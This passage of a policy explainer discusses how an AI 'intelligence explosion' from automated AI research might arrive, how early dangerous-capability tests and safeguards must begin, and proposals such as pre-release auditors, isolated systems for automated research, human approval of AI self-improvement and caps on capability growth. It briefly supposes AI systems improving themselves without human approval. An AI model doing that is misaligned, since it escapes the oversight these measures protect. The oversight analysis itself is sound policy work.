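The paper and Cunningham and colleagues' calculation are compatible. Hinton, Bengio and the others think an explosion has not begun but the newest systems are probably close to the turning point, while Cunningham and colleagues find a loop that is still too weak to cause one but is getting stronger. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) notes that the 22 also accept that hardware limits, hard-to-automate work and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion. Forecasters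 therefore have reason to keep the current trend as their central estimate, give serious weight to a much faster one, and watch how much each new model speeds up research.

### When to test models and apply rules

Safety measures take time to build, so companies and governments have to begin before a model becomes dangerous. Google DeepMind's plan depends on progress being continuous enough for it to prepare a few generations ahead. Allowing for a jump means starting earlier:

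warning level = danger level − monthly progress × (months to prepare + months a model might be ahead of trend)

As an invented example, suppose that models become dangerous at 180 on the ECI and that safeguards take six months to build. If progress continues smoothly at 14 points a year, work on the safeguards can wait until the best model scores 173. That starting point drops to 167 to allow for a release five months ahead of trend, and to 164 to allow for a three-point error in the score as well. If progress also became twice as fast, it would drop to about 151, which the best models passed in 2025.

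An overall index is a poor basis for such a warning because dangerous skills can advance faster than the average. Mythos was about seven months ahead of trend in cybersecurity, by Epoch AI's estimate, and less far ahead on the general index. Testers therefore need to develop hard, unsaturated tests for each dangerous skill and run them on every substantially stronger model. Testing every six months would be too slow if a single release can bring seven months of progress.

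Tests at public release may also come too late. Anthropic's partners were using Mythos about two months before the public got Fable 5, and a company can use a new model in its own research before anyone outside has access. GovAI lists measures aimed at the period before release, such as placing auditors inside AI companies, requiring the companies to report how much of their research AI does, and confining automated research to isolated computer systems.

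In 2024, scientists proposed a stricter rule under which no AI system could improve itself or another AI system without explicit human approval and help. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) points out that it is unclear what would count as meaningful approval under this rule. The question becomes harder as people supervise more of the work only at a high level.

Hinton, Bengio and the others also suggest limiting how fast capabilities can grow. This would address the danger of sudden progress, but a regulator would struggle to enforce it with today's measures. A limit of 14 ECI points a year, checked every three months, would allow a rise of 3.5 points between checks. Individual scores are uncertain by about three points in either direction, so the regulator often couldn't tell whether a company had broken the limit.

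The regulator would also have to decide whose progress to count. Between November 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's best score rose about twice as fast as the industry's record. A limit on each company's progress would have stopped Anthropic from catching up, but a limit on the record would have let it gain several points before the rule applied. Exame reports a related warning from the paper that badly designed rules could let a government slow down every company except its favourite.

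Some preparations don't require predicting the date or size of the next jump. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes 23 "low-regret" policies that the think tank IFP proposes for dealing with automated AI research. Reporting requirements and plans for a major cyberattack fit that description, because they would also be useful if progress were steady. The case for adopting them early is strongest if a jump is possible, because a government that waits for clear evidence of one may have only the months between two releases to act.
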